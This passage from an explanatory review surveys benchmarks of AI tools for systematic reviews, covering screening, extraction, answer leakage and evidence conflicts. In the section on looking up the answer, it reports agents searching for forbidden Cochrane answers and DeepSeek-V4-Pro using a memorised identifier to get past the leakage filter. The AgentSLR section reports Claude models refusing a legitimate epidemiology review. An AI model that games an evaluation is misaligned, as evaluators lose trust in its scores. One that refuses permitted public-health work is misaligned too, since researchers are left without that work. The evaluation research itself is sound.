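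The team has since answered part of this by adding the risk-of-bias test. They have also narrowed their claims, from an "end-to-end" workflow with "superhuman performance" in the earlier abstract, a phrase Cao used again in May 2026, to "high performance" on three labour-intensive tasks in the current preprint. Clark's points about design, search and writing still apply. Outsiders have had little chance to test the rest. A librarian writing on UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page could not assess the tool in July 2025 for lack of access, and the page lists it as unreleased as of 2026.

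### Extraction from less orderly studies

Studies of epidemics generally report their results in less standard ways than clinical trials do, which makes the results harder for a system to copy accurately. One paper may give several estimates of how many people each patient infects, split by age group or region, with some of the figures only in a table. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a test on this kind of literature. Researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere ran the test with an Imperial group that reviews research on pathogens the World Health Organization considers likely to cause epidemics, such as Ebola, Lassa and Zika.

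The researchers built AgentSLR, a workflow that covers a review from search to extraction. They scored each stage after the search separately against the Imperial group's decisions. They matched 16,248 open-access articles, about 27% of the group's records, to those decisions. A check on 1,004 paywalled articles gave broadly similar results.

The study tested five models: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Kimi K2.5 had the highest F1 for screening titles and abstracts (0.77), and gpt-oss-120b had the highest for screening full texts (0.87).

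Extraction was harder for every model. The models were fairly good at noticing that a paper contained a relevant kind of data, with average scores of 0.72 to 0.80. Their averages fell to between 0.61 and 0.67 on the individual fields, such as the value, its uncertainty and the population it applied to. No model reached 0.60 on the basic epidemiological quantities. Errors in these fields are hard to see in a finished synthesis, because a number may come from the cited paper but belong to a different group of patients.

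The screening procedure also affected which studies were kept. When gpt-oss-120b screened abstracts first and then full texts, as human teams do, it kept 81% of the relevant articles. It kept 89% when it went straight to the full texts, because abstracts often leave out the figures that make a study relevant. When humans screened the abstracts and the model read the full texts, recall was 92%.

Six epidemiologists then judged a sample of gpt-oss-120b's output. They considered only 40% of the mathematical models of disease spread it had flagged to be relevant, compared with 66% of the epidemiological quantities. gpt-oss-120b repeatedly treated results that a paper cited from earlier work as that paper's own findings, which would count the same data twice in a meta-analysis. The experts still found the output a useful starting point that they could correct.

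The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but both models refused the task. The researchers blame content filters that treat epidemiological terms as possible signs of dangerous intent, and they report the same problem with every Claude model above version 4.0. Such refusals can stop a legitimate public-health review, and because a company can change its filters at any time, a review that ran last month may not run again. They recommend open models that research teams can run themselves. In this comparison, the open model gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as GPT-5.2, averaging 0.70 across all stages compared with 0.69, and cost about $14 per pathogen compared with about $1,350.

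As with otto-SR, the researchers now describe their work more modestly. The project's code page, *AgentSLR*, presents the workflow as a pipeline for complete reviews, but in the paper they conclude that the models they tested are not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### Marking the conclusion

Neither project graded the final written summary, which is the part most people read. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) set out to grade it in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* Their benchmark, SciConBench, held 9,214 questions by October 2026. A language model writes each question from the stated objective of a Cochrane review, and the review's published conclusion serves as the right answer. The AI agent searches the web and answers in a paragraph.

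To mark the paragraph, language models split it and the Cochrane conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each hold one piece of information. Another model then judges whether the Cochrane review supports each fact in the AI's answer, contradicts it or does neither. It also checks which facts in the Cochrane conclusion the answer covers. The scores are:

factual precision = (share of the answer's facts supported) × (1 − share contradicted)

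factual recall = share of the Cochrane conclusion's facts that the answer covers

factual F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The vitamin D review can serve as an illustration. Suppose its conclusion contains four facts: the overall effect was not statistically significant, the evidence was of moderate quality, smaller trials tended to show more benefit, and people with the lowest starting levels showed no clear benefit. An AI answer contains five:

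| Fact in the AI's answer | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The overall effect was not statistically significant | Supported |
| Smaller trials tended to show more benefit | Supported |
| The analysis covered forty trials | Supported |
| The evidence was of high quality | Contradicted |
| Vitamin D helps to keep bones healthy | Neither |

Three of the five facts have support and one contradicts the review, so precision is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The answer covers two of the four reference facts, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.49. Correcting the claim about quality would improve both precision and recall, raising F1 to 0.77. Deleting the sentence about bones instead would raise F1 to 0.53, even though it is true.

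Jung and colleagues first tested eight systems on 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. The best, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 when the researchers blocked access to the answers. The Cochrane reviews supported 45% of its statements, contradicted 6% and did neither for 49%, a group that can include true statements on points the review did not mention. The score therefore does not mean that two-thirds of its statements were false. More worryingly, its answers covered only 32% of the facts in the Cochrane conclusions.

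Its answers contained about 30 facts each, so even a low error rate per fact adds up, and 73% of the answers contradicted the Cochrane review at least once. Some of those contradictions concerned the main point. In one example from the paper, Gemini 3 Pro reported "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with evidence of low to very low certainty.

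The marking is only moderately reliable. Two doctors who labelled a sample of the AI's facts agreed with each other on 69% of them, and the automatic judge's labels matched the doctors' about as often. For recall, the doctors agreed 83% of the time. Averages over hundreds of reviews can still be used to rank systems, but the score for any single answer is rough.

In September 2026 the team tested seven newer models on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324, including Claude Opus 5.5, which abstained on five of the questions. The reviews differ from those in the first test, so GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement over 0.337 is approximate. Any model whose training data extend past July 2025 may also have seen some of the answers.

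### Looking up the answer

Leakage is a serious problem for these tests because Cochrane publishes its conclusions online. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung reports finding in the logs that agents had searched for the Cochrane reviews even though their instructions forbade it. The team therefore built a filter, which they call a clean room, that removes Cochrane pages, results containing "Cochrane" or the review's title, and search results published after the review. In a check of 150 tool outputs, the filter had caught every copy of the reference reviews, but a few indirect leaks, such as news coverage, got through.

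Agents can get round such a filter. The team found DeepSeek-V4-Pro using a review's identifier, which it had memorised in training, to fetch the article from a different database. They blocked that route and expect to keep updating the rules.

The table shows factual F1 for four systems on the first set of reviews.

| Model | From memory | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
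| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Every system did worse in the clean room. o3-deep-research lost a third of its score, so a test on the open web would have made it look much better at weighing evidence than it was. GPT-5.1 without web access almost matched the best agent in the clean room. It could not have memorised the reviews, which were published after its training, but Cochrane often updates old reviews and it may have known earlier versions. Some guesses are also likely to be right, such as that the evidence on a medical question is weak.

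The clean room may be too strict, because its filter also blocks ordinary research papers that mention Cochrane. Such papers often do, for instance when they use its methods. In the team's check, up to 12% of what the filter blocked was harmless, depending on the tool. Part of the fall in scores could therefore come from lost evidence.

For someone with a medical question, finding the Cochrane review is exactly what a good tool should do. The clean-room score is the better guide for questions that nobody has reviewed, and the open-web score for questions that somebody has. Jung and colleagues also audited three public tools without any filter:

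| Tool | Factual F1 | Share of Cochrane facts covered | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 34% | 56% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 35% | 59% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 52% | 51% |

OpenEvidence, which is made for clinicians, did best. Only 3% of its statements contradicted the Cochrane review, but its answers were long enough that half of them contained at least one such statement. The researchers asked each tool for a paragraph on the strengths, limitations and contradictions of the evidence. Few members of the public would phrase a question that way, so the audit may not reflect the answers they usually get. It does show that a tool can have access to the right review and still misreport it.

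### Why the scores are so far apart

The search may explain part of the difference, since otto-SR was given its records and the SciConBench agents had to find theirs. But errors in combining the evidence seem to have been more common than search errors. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found errors in retrieving or choosing sources in 6 of them, and errors in combining the evidence in 18. For example, agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, or gave precise figures that appeared in none of their sources. The sample is small, but it suggests that supplying the right studies would not be enough to prevent these failures. The benchmark MedEvidence tests this by giving models the source studies.

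The task probably matters more. Screening is a series of yes-or-no decisions, and a reviewer can check each one. An agent writing a conclusion also has to weigh the studies and judge how confident to be, and a mistake in either can make several of its claims wrong.

The choice of measure also makes some systems look better than others. Specificity can look high even when many of the records a system lets through are irrelevant, if nearly all the records it screens are irrelevant. If 300 of the 32,357 records in otto-SR's screening test were relevant, a specificity of 97.9% would mean letting through about 670 irrelevant records alongside 290 relevant ones. The same performance would give a precision of 30% and an F1 of 0.46.

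In AgentSLR, gpt-oss-120b's fields for epidemiological quantities had an F1 score of 0.54 against the Imperial group's records, but epidemiologists who read the output judged 77% of the fields accurate. F1 also counts what the model left out, and experts may accept a correct value that the original reviewers had recorded in another form. The experts' figure is much closer to otto-SR's 93.1%, and part of the remaining gap may be because clinical trials are much tidier than epidemiological studies.

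Leakage could have helped otto-SR as well, because its developers tested it on published reviews that may have been in its models' training data. The effect on screening is hard to guess, because a model that has memorised a review's conclusion has not necessarily memorised which of several thousand records the reviewers kept, though it might identify a well-known trial. The Imperial group's extracted data were also partly public, and models still did poorly on them, so public availability alone does not produce high scores.

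### When the reference review is wrong

All three projects use human reviews as the answer key, and human reviews contain mistakes. In otto-SR's Cochrane test, the original reviews included only 64 of the 114 eligible studies. A system that kept exactly those 114 would seem to have made 50 errors when marked against the original reviews, giving it a precision of 56%. Its precision would rise to 100% once human checkers confirmed that the 50 extra studies belonged. otto-SR's own screening test has the same problem because it relied on the original reviewers' decisions. If the five reviews in that test were as incomplete as the twelve from Cochrane, some of the records that otto-SR was marked wrong for keeping were relevant.

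Rechecking only the disagreements between the AI and the original reviewers introduces its own bias. Each recheck either confirms that the AI was wrong or finds that it was right, so the AI's score can rise but not fall. Nobody rechecks the cases where they agreed, so a relevant study that both left out goes undetected.

It can be hard to tell whether the conclusions of an AI review and a human review disagree. In an example from Jung and colleagues, o3-deep-research reported that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had not significantly improved survival or recovery, and named two large trials. The Cochrane review had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Jung and colleagues class this as an error about the direction of the effect, but both statements could be true, because the AI was describing early open surgery while the Cochrane conclusion covers surgery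 to remove the clot in general. The AI's statement is still misleading as an answer to the question, because it leaves out the more favourable overall result.

SciConBench also has no score for an independent human team. The Cochrane authors' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers. This shows that the marking system gives a right answer a high score, but not how well a second group of experts would do if they reviewed the question from scratch. They would word things differently and might include other studies, so they would surely score below 0.95. Without knowing how far below, nobody can say how much of the gap between 0.411 and 0.95 is a failing of the AI.

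The answer key is least reliable on disputed questions. An AI that perfectly reproduced the favourable growth mindset meta-analysis would fail if the evaluator had used the unfavourable one as the key. Screening tests avoid this problem by fixing the eligibility criteria in advance, but reviewers often disagree about those criteria, so a system can score 97% without making the difficult decision of which criteria to use. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most Cochrane conclusions stay the same when the reviews are updated. This makes out-of-date answers in the benchmark less of a concern, but it also suggests that the answers to relatively few of its questions have changed as evidence came in.

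A planned trial, described in slides published by the National Academies, would remove some of these problems. It will use 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, allocate AI tools at random, and compare conventional, partly automated and fully automated work on the same review tasks. It will drop tools that do badly and add new ones as they appear. Because the updates will be new, the AI should have no finished answer to look up, and the human reviewers' work will provide the comparison that SciConBench lacks.

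## Stage-by-stage tests of which studies are missed or dropped

A score for a finished AI review does not show which step went wrong. A relevant study can go missing because the search didn't find it, the system discarded it, or the system failed to extract its result. These losses compound, so a system that finds 90% of the relevant studies, keeps 80% of those and extracts usable results from 75% of the remainder will base its answer on 54% of the relevant studies. Several research teams have tested the steps separately and found large losses at all three, though not in every system.

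### Searching for 102 known articles

The most detailed test of searching comes from meteorology. A "Spanish plume" is a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. In 2025 David Schultz and two colleagues published a review of how scientists use the term, based on 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain it. Four of the articles were about the plume, 14 more relied on it in their argument, and 84 mentioned it only in passing.

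Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used this list as an answer key. In late July and early August 2026, they asked five AI tools to find every peer-reviewed article containing the exact phrase.

| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
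| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |

Together, the five tools found 57 articles. The true total may be slightly higher, because Gemini reported 35 but named only 16.

The task was harder than most review searches because most of the 102 articles mentioned the plume only in passing. A search of titles and abstracts won't find an article that mentions it once, deep in the discussion section. Reviews of drug trials rarely have this problem, because a trial's abstract normally names the drug. But the tools also missed many of the 18 articles that discussed the plume substantially, with each tool finding between 4 and 12.

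### Paywalls, blocked robots and scanned pages

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use the user's browser, so the researchers could test how much library access mattered. They ran both with the same prompt, first without any login and then with one for the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
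|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Share of those published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Share of those published from 2020 | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

The same model, with the same instructions, found five times as many articles once it could open them. This is a much bigger difference than one would expect from using a better model, so a test of an AI search tool is not very informative unless the testers report what the tool could open. However, the login gave the agents the subscriptions and also got them past some websites that had been blocking them, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Each tool also ran only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

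Besides paywalls, blocks on automated access limited what the tools could find. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests. Without a login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in the society's journals. Codex could access the site and found eight of them. Google Scholar also blocked Codex with a test meant to keep out bots.

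Other articles were hard to find even for a tool with full access. The magazine *Weather* holds 35 of the 102 articles, more than any other journal, and its publisher offers issues from before about 2005 only as scanned images, whose text cannot be searched. The five tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from those years, compared with 7 of the 11 equally old articles in other journals. A search for "Spanish plume" also returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, but 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts.

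These barriers skew a review towards recent work. Without controlled logins, the five tools together found 78% of the articles published from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Such a review may still get the right answer if the findings have been stable, but it is more likely to go wrong if early and late studies disagree, because it will cover one side more fully.

They also skew a review towards open-access work, more in some fields than in others. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research agent that can read only open-access papers. Its developers cite estimates that over 80% of papers are open in astronomy and tropical medicine, about half in biomedicine, and under 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. They conclude that such an agent may miss around half of the relevant literature in some fields. The estimates come largely from studies published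 in 2018, and the open share has probably grown since.

The references that models give show the same slant. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that, among references from ten models that the researchers confirmed as real, 77% to 92% were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of published work in general. The typical confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields tested had 50 to 100. Human authors also favour well-known papers, so a comparison with human reference lists would be fairer than one with all published papers. Even so, a review needs small trials with disappointing results, which tend to attract few citations.

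### Other tests of AI searching

Low recall also occurs outside weather research. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (2025) describes a test on dental implants in which two human reviewers found 23 relevant articles in PubMed. ChatGPT Deep Research found 11 of them and added two irrelevant ones. It took 19 minutes, while the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

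*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) found that different users who searched for the same thing often got different articles. The chat tools also returned many duplicates. Because each answer listed only a few articles, a user who kept seeing the same ones might wrongly conclude that no others existed.

Human searches also miss studies. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, from 2025, compares the AI tool Elicit with the original searches for four finished reviews. For each review, Elicit found eligible studies that the original authors had missed, but the researchers did not think it was ready to replace a conventional search. Reviewers can benefit from adding an AI search to a conventional one even if the AI search alone would be inadequate.

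### What the tools did with all 102 articles

To test reading separately from searching, Al Kalbani and colleagues next gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asked each to build a database with one row per article. The tools were Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads.

All three recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume substantially, but they also classed many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial (79% for Codex, 77% for NotebookLM and 40% for Claude Code). Only about a fifth of the articles that Codex classed as substantial actually were. This error adds weak evidence rather than losing good evidence. In a disputed field, it could make it look as if dozens of papers had examined a claim when most had only repeated it.

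The tools copied quotations far more accurately than they judged the importance of articles. Every quotation in the Codex and Claude Code databases matched the cited article word for word, and NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations. A reader who checked only the quotations would therefore have found almost nothing wrong, even though the databases misjudged the importance of up to two-thirds of the articles.

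Each of the three tools then wrote a synthesis on ten set themes, such as where the air in the plume comes from and what researchers disagree about. Two experts scored the results from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which tool had written them. Reviewer A was Schultz, who had led the original review, and reviewer B was Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on it.

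| Tool | Accuracy (A / B) | Insight (A / B) | Mean of all five criteria (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 / 3.7 | 3.4 / 2.3 | 3.68 / 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 2.4 | 3.34 / 2.92 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 2.5 | 4.32 / 2.82 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. Schultz ranked Claude Code first and Codex last, while Anderson-Frey ranked Codex narrowly first. Their scores matched exactly only 24% of the time, so the rankings are weak evidence of which tool is best. The researchers' prompt penalised unsupported statements in several ways and didn't include a request for interpretation, which may partly explain the low marks for insight.

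More worryingly, all three tools overstated how far the literature agreed, even though the prompt told them not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". This is false consensus, in which a synthesis reports agreement that the underlying studies do not show. One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist, repeating an error found in several of the articles. The 1968 paper that first described the mechanism defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the synthesis's citations would not have caught the error, because the synthesis had repeated the articles accurately.

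Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 of the substantial ones. Codex cited 27 articles and missed five of the 18. Selection is meant to keep the studies that count as evidence and leave out the rest, and neither tool did this.

### Relevant studies that the system found and then dropped

Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a much larger scale in *MetaSyn*. They collected 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, set aside 86 for testing, and recorded which studies each had included. They built a shared collection of 140,585 PubMed records that contained those studies and many similar ones that did not qualify. An AI system receives a review's question and must produce a report listing the articles the system included.

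In the simplest set-up, a search program ranked the whole collection and gave a language model the titles, years and abstracts of the top 200 records, and the original eligibility criteria. The model then wrote the report in one go. The researchers also tested two more elaborate systems with GPT-5.4: ProtoMA, which screens records before it writes, and GPT-Researcher, which searches repeatedly.

| System | Relevant articles in the candidate pool | Relevant articles in the final list | Precision of the final list |
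|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one go | 91.7% | 51.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM-5.1, one go | 91.7% | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4, one go | 91.7% | 48.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoMA | 79.3% | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-Researcher | 72.3% | 30.3% | 76.7% |

The search worked well, but it had advantages a live search lacks. The researchers had trained the search program on other reviews from the same set and built the collection partly by looking up the titles of the included studies. The models then dropped more relevant articles than the search had missed. With the 200-record pool, they received more than nine-tenths of the relevant articles and listed about half.

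Even when GPT-5.4 received only the articles that belonged in the review, with no irrelevant records to distract it, it listed just 48.0% of them, and in 8 of the 86 reviews it listed none. Leaving out the eligibility criteria also made little difference. In the ordinary set-up, which included irrelevant records, GPT-5.4 listed 47.4% of the relevant articles when it had to write its own criteria.

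The researchers also tested a rule that uses no language model. They put the relevant articles at the top of the ranking and took the first 12 records as the final list. This captured 74.4% of the relevant articles, compared with 48.6% for GPT-5.4 working from the same ranking. The rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which articles are relevant, but it shows that a list of normal length had room for more relevant articles than GPT-5.4 selected.

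There are at least two possible reasons for the loss. The models may have judged many eligible articles ineligible because they saw only abstracts, which often omit details that the criteria require, whereas human reviewers read full texts. The models may also have named about a dozen representative studies when the task called for a complete list. The one-go systems listed 10 to 13 articles on average, although the prompt set no limit and the collection contained an average of 19.5 relevant articles per test review.

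ProtoMA helps separate the two explanations because it had to make an explicit decision on each candidate. It still rejected about half of the relevant articles it had found, so short lists cannot be the only cause of the omissions. However, ProtoMA screened 25 records at a time and cut each abstract to 500 characters, which is often less than half of it. A better screening step might have kept far more.

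Different systems also dropped different articles. Together, the lists from all twelve configurations in the main test contained 75.7% of the relevant articles, far more than any single list. Combining several systems' lists would recover some of the dropped articles, though someone would have to screen out the additional irrelevant ones.

### How 95% accuracy hid the loss

GPT-5.4's screening accuracy in this test was 95.1%, although it missed about half of the relevant articles. The average pool of 200 records contained about 17 relevant articles, and GPT-5.4 listed roughly 8.5 of them. It missed the rest and listed about 1.5 irrelevant articles, so about 10 of its 200 decisions were wrong. A system that listed nothing would have scored 91.5%, because most of the records were irrelevant.

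The dental implant test has the same flaw. ChatGPT Deep Research scored 88.7% for accuracy while missing more than half of the relevant articles, and an empty list would have scored 81%. Choosing a model by its accuracy can also lead a reviewer to the wrong tool for a first pass, where recall matters most. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) tested four systems on 244 documents about AI and work. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate at 82.8%, but GPT-5 had the highest recall at 91.8%.

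### Screening one record at a time

Selection can work much better than it did in MetaSyn. For example, the otto-SR pipeline kept 96.7% of relevant studies in its own test. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI model to repeat the screening for two published reviews on liver disease. The model kept 93% of the relevant records in one and 86% in the other, but there were few relevant records, so the 95% intervals extend down to 66% and 65%. Most of the records the model missed had abstracts that did not clearly describe the methods or the patients.

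In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on screening for their own review of methods for automating literature reviews. The review started from 42,981 records. Prompts that spelled out what to include and exclude raised the average screening score by 28.8%. The best arrangement had several models vote and kept a record if either of two groups passed a low threshold. It kept every relevant test record and spared people about 90% of the reading. Its precision was 27.5%, so they still had to read three or four records for each relevant one.

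The finding that screening kept every relevant record needs some caution, because the test set held at most 52 relevant records and the researchers chose the voting thresholds by their performance on that same set. Recall on the full collection was probably closer to 92%, judging from a small sample of the discarded records. For full texts, Llama 3.3-70B also kept every relevant paper, with a precision of 91%. But 172 of the 200 papers in that labelled set were relevant, so keeping all 200 would have given perfect recall and a precision of 86%.

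These results probably differ from MetaSyn's because the systems worked differently. A system that must answer yes or no for each record cannot skip half of them without judging them, and its designers can tell it to keep doubtful cases. A model that reads 200 abstracts and writes a report can leave studies out without making a decision about each one. The reviews and models also differed, so confirming this explanation would require testing both methods with the same model and the same records.

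### Results missing from the extracted data

A study that passes selection can still drop out at extraction. If the system copies a trial's average result but not its standard deviation, the usual formulas cannot calculate a weight for the trial, so it contributes nothing to the pooled estimate.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, measured this on 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses on blood pressure, diabetes and bone health. Precision here is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of the required items that the model extracted correctly. The team tested three models in April 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 were new at the time, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model from 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since. For statistical results, such as means, standard deviations and sample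 sizes, the three scored as follows:

| Model | Recall, general prompt | Recall, tailored prompt | Precision, tailored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| Grok-3 | 39% | 70% | 92% |

Most of what the models extracted was right, but they left out a great deal. Missing items made up 87.8% of all errors, and wrong values only 10.3%. The tailored prompts, which named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed, helped far more than anything else the team tried. A review protocol would list those outcomes anyway. Asking a model to check its own work added less than two percentage points to recall on average, and merging the answers of all three models added about six.

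Readers can easily overlook low recall when precision is high. Someone who checks ten extracted numbers against the papers will probably find nine or ten correct and conclude that the extraction is sound. To find a missing number, they would have to read the paper without knowing what to look for.

Newer models do much better when the task is narrow. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) gave seven models 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein, along with a detailed prompt written by an expert. GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the required items correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. The researchers calculated these scores after correcting several errors in their answer key, which they noticed because almost every model disagreed with it.

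The models nearly always found the main numbers. They were weaker on what the numbers described, and identified the correct protein preparation only 80.7% of the time. Two papers existed only as scans, and the text-recognition software garbled their exponents, which can make a value wrong by a factor of ten or more. Results also varied from run to run. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% in the other four, so the team recommends running each extraction at least five times. When research agents also had to find the papers, they missed some references and invented others.

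Open-ended information remains much harder to extract. In SciLitBench, the best models gave the correct publication year for 97% of 888 papers. But no model recovered more than 30% of the evaluation results that human readers had recorded, or more than 25% of the limitations. Zabaleta and Lin also ran Llama 3.3-70B through all the stages on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the first screening. Of the 33 papers that reached extraction, it extracted every field correctly for only four.

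These figures come from a single review, and the open-ended tests used only open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so stronger models would probably recover more. The order of difficulty is still plausible, because a year has one right answer, while two careful readers may list different limitations for the same paper. Limitations matter a lot in a disputed literature because they often explain why one study should count for less than another.

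### When a missing study changes the answer

Losing half of the studies does not necessarily make the conclusion wrong. It depends on which half. In the invented example of six studies, the full set gave an estimate of 0.175, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.345. Three ways of losing half of them give very different results:

| Studies kept | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 6 | 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.43 |
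| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.11 |

All three systems would have a recall of 50%. The first keeps a mixture of studies, so its estimate hardly moves and its interval widens, as it should with less evidence. The second and third each report only one side of the dispute, with more confidence than the full set of studies would justify. Interpreting recall therefore requires some information about what the missing studies found, which none of the search or screening scores provides.

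MetaSyn comes closest, because Xie and colleagues also checked the direction of each report's conclusion. They labelled each original review as positive, negative or mixed (which included null and conflicting results). The systems' reports matched these labels for 51% to 62% of the reviews. Random guessing would match 33%, and always choosing the most common label would match more.

These scores did not rise with the share of relevant studies listed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed 45.4% of the relevant articles with the simplest search program and got the direction right 59.3% of the time. With the best search program, it listed 51.2% and got the direction right 51.2% of the time. The decline may be due to chance, because with 86 reviews each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The scores don't show whether the wrong conclusions came from missing studies or from poor weighing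 of the ones the systems had. When GPT-5.4 received only the right studies, the researchers reported how many it listed but not how often it got the direction right, which would have helped to distinguish between these causes.

*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced individual errors through the stored output of three systems that carry out a whole meta-analysis. One trial may report the same outcome at three months and at a year, for all participants and for a subgroup, so a system can copy a number correctly and still have the wrong result for the question. It found that such mix-ups, and plain omissions, could change both the numbers used in the statistics and which result the system assessed for risk of bias, and that the errors then carried over into the final report.

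Their own system links each number to the passage it came from and records the study, comparison, group, outcome and time point it belongs to. In an end-to-end test on seven reviews, the system reached an F1 score of 77%, almost ten points above the best rival. Readers can use the links to check the source of each number, but a study that the system never found has no entry to check.

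## Controlled experiments with studies that disagree

Researchers can give a model a fixed set of conflicting studies and ask what they show together. This tests how well the model weighs evidence, separately from how well it searches for and selects studies. Every model works from the same evidence, so a missing study cannot explain a wrong answer.

Using a fixed set of papers matters because the choice of papers can greatly change a synthesis. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had one language model write two reviews of research on food systems from different sets of papers. It received the same prompt both times, which didn't ask for a particular slant. The review based on papers the model had selected was mainstream and politically neutral. The review based on the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant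 Western research community, was critical and paid attention to power.

### Four kinds of evidence

Zhang, Ma and colleagues published a test of this kind, with 3,602 questions, in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (November 2026). They searched a database of relations extracted from PubMed papers for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, that some papers link positively and others negatively. Each question comes with two to four abstracts. A DeepSeek model proposed a label and an answer for each set, and two reviewers checked them against the abstracts. The team kept only items that both reviewers accepted in full and that passed a final check by a language model.

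The labels sort the evidence into four states:

| State | Questions | Example question | What the abstracts report | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | How is the drug interferon linked to a low white cell count? | Interferon is linked to low counts, and adding the plant compound matrine reduces the risk | Combine the findings |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | How does oxidised LDL cholesterol affect the release of cytochrome c, a protein involved in cell death? | Release increases in muscle cells from the human aorta, while a study of another cell type reports reduced movement of the protein | Give the finding for the cell type in question |
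| Substantive conflict | 780 | What is the relationship between the heart hormone ANP and the kidney enzyme renin? | Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin, others that it inhibits it | Choose one conclusion (the reviewers chose inhibition) and give the contrary findings as limitations |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? | The studies cover only prolactin's effect on sodium | Say that the studies do not answer the question |

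A conflict between studies is only apparent if the study conditions explain the disagreement, and substantive if they don't. The conflict in the cholesterol example is only apparent, because the studies used different cells. In the ANP example, nothing in the abstracts reconciles the results, so anyone who wants an answer has to decide which studies deserve more weight.

Eight models first classified the evidence into one of the four states. In a separate run, they answered the question, and a language model acting as a judge checked whether each answer took the expected kind of position, was based on the abstracts, covered the contrary findings and stayed consistent. The judge then compared each answer's main conclusion with the reviewers' conclusion.

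The models often made conflicts look milder than they were. On average they recognised 80.5% of the compatible sets but only 47.8% of the apparent conflicts and 50.6% of the substantive ones. They labelled 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible and 34.9% of substantive conflicts as merely apparent. The second error is easy to miss, because the answer mentions the disagreement but attributes it to a difference in conditions that does not explain it.

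### Answers to substantive conflicts

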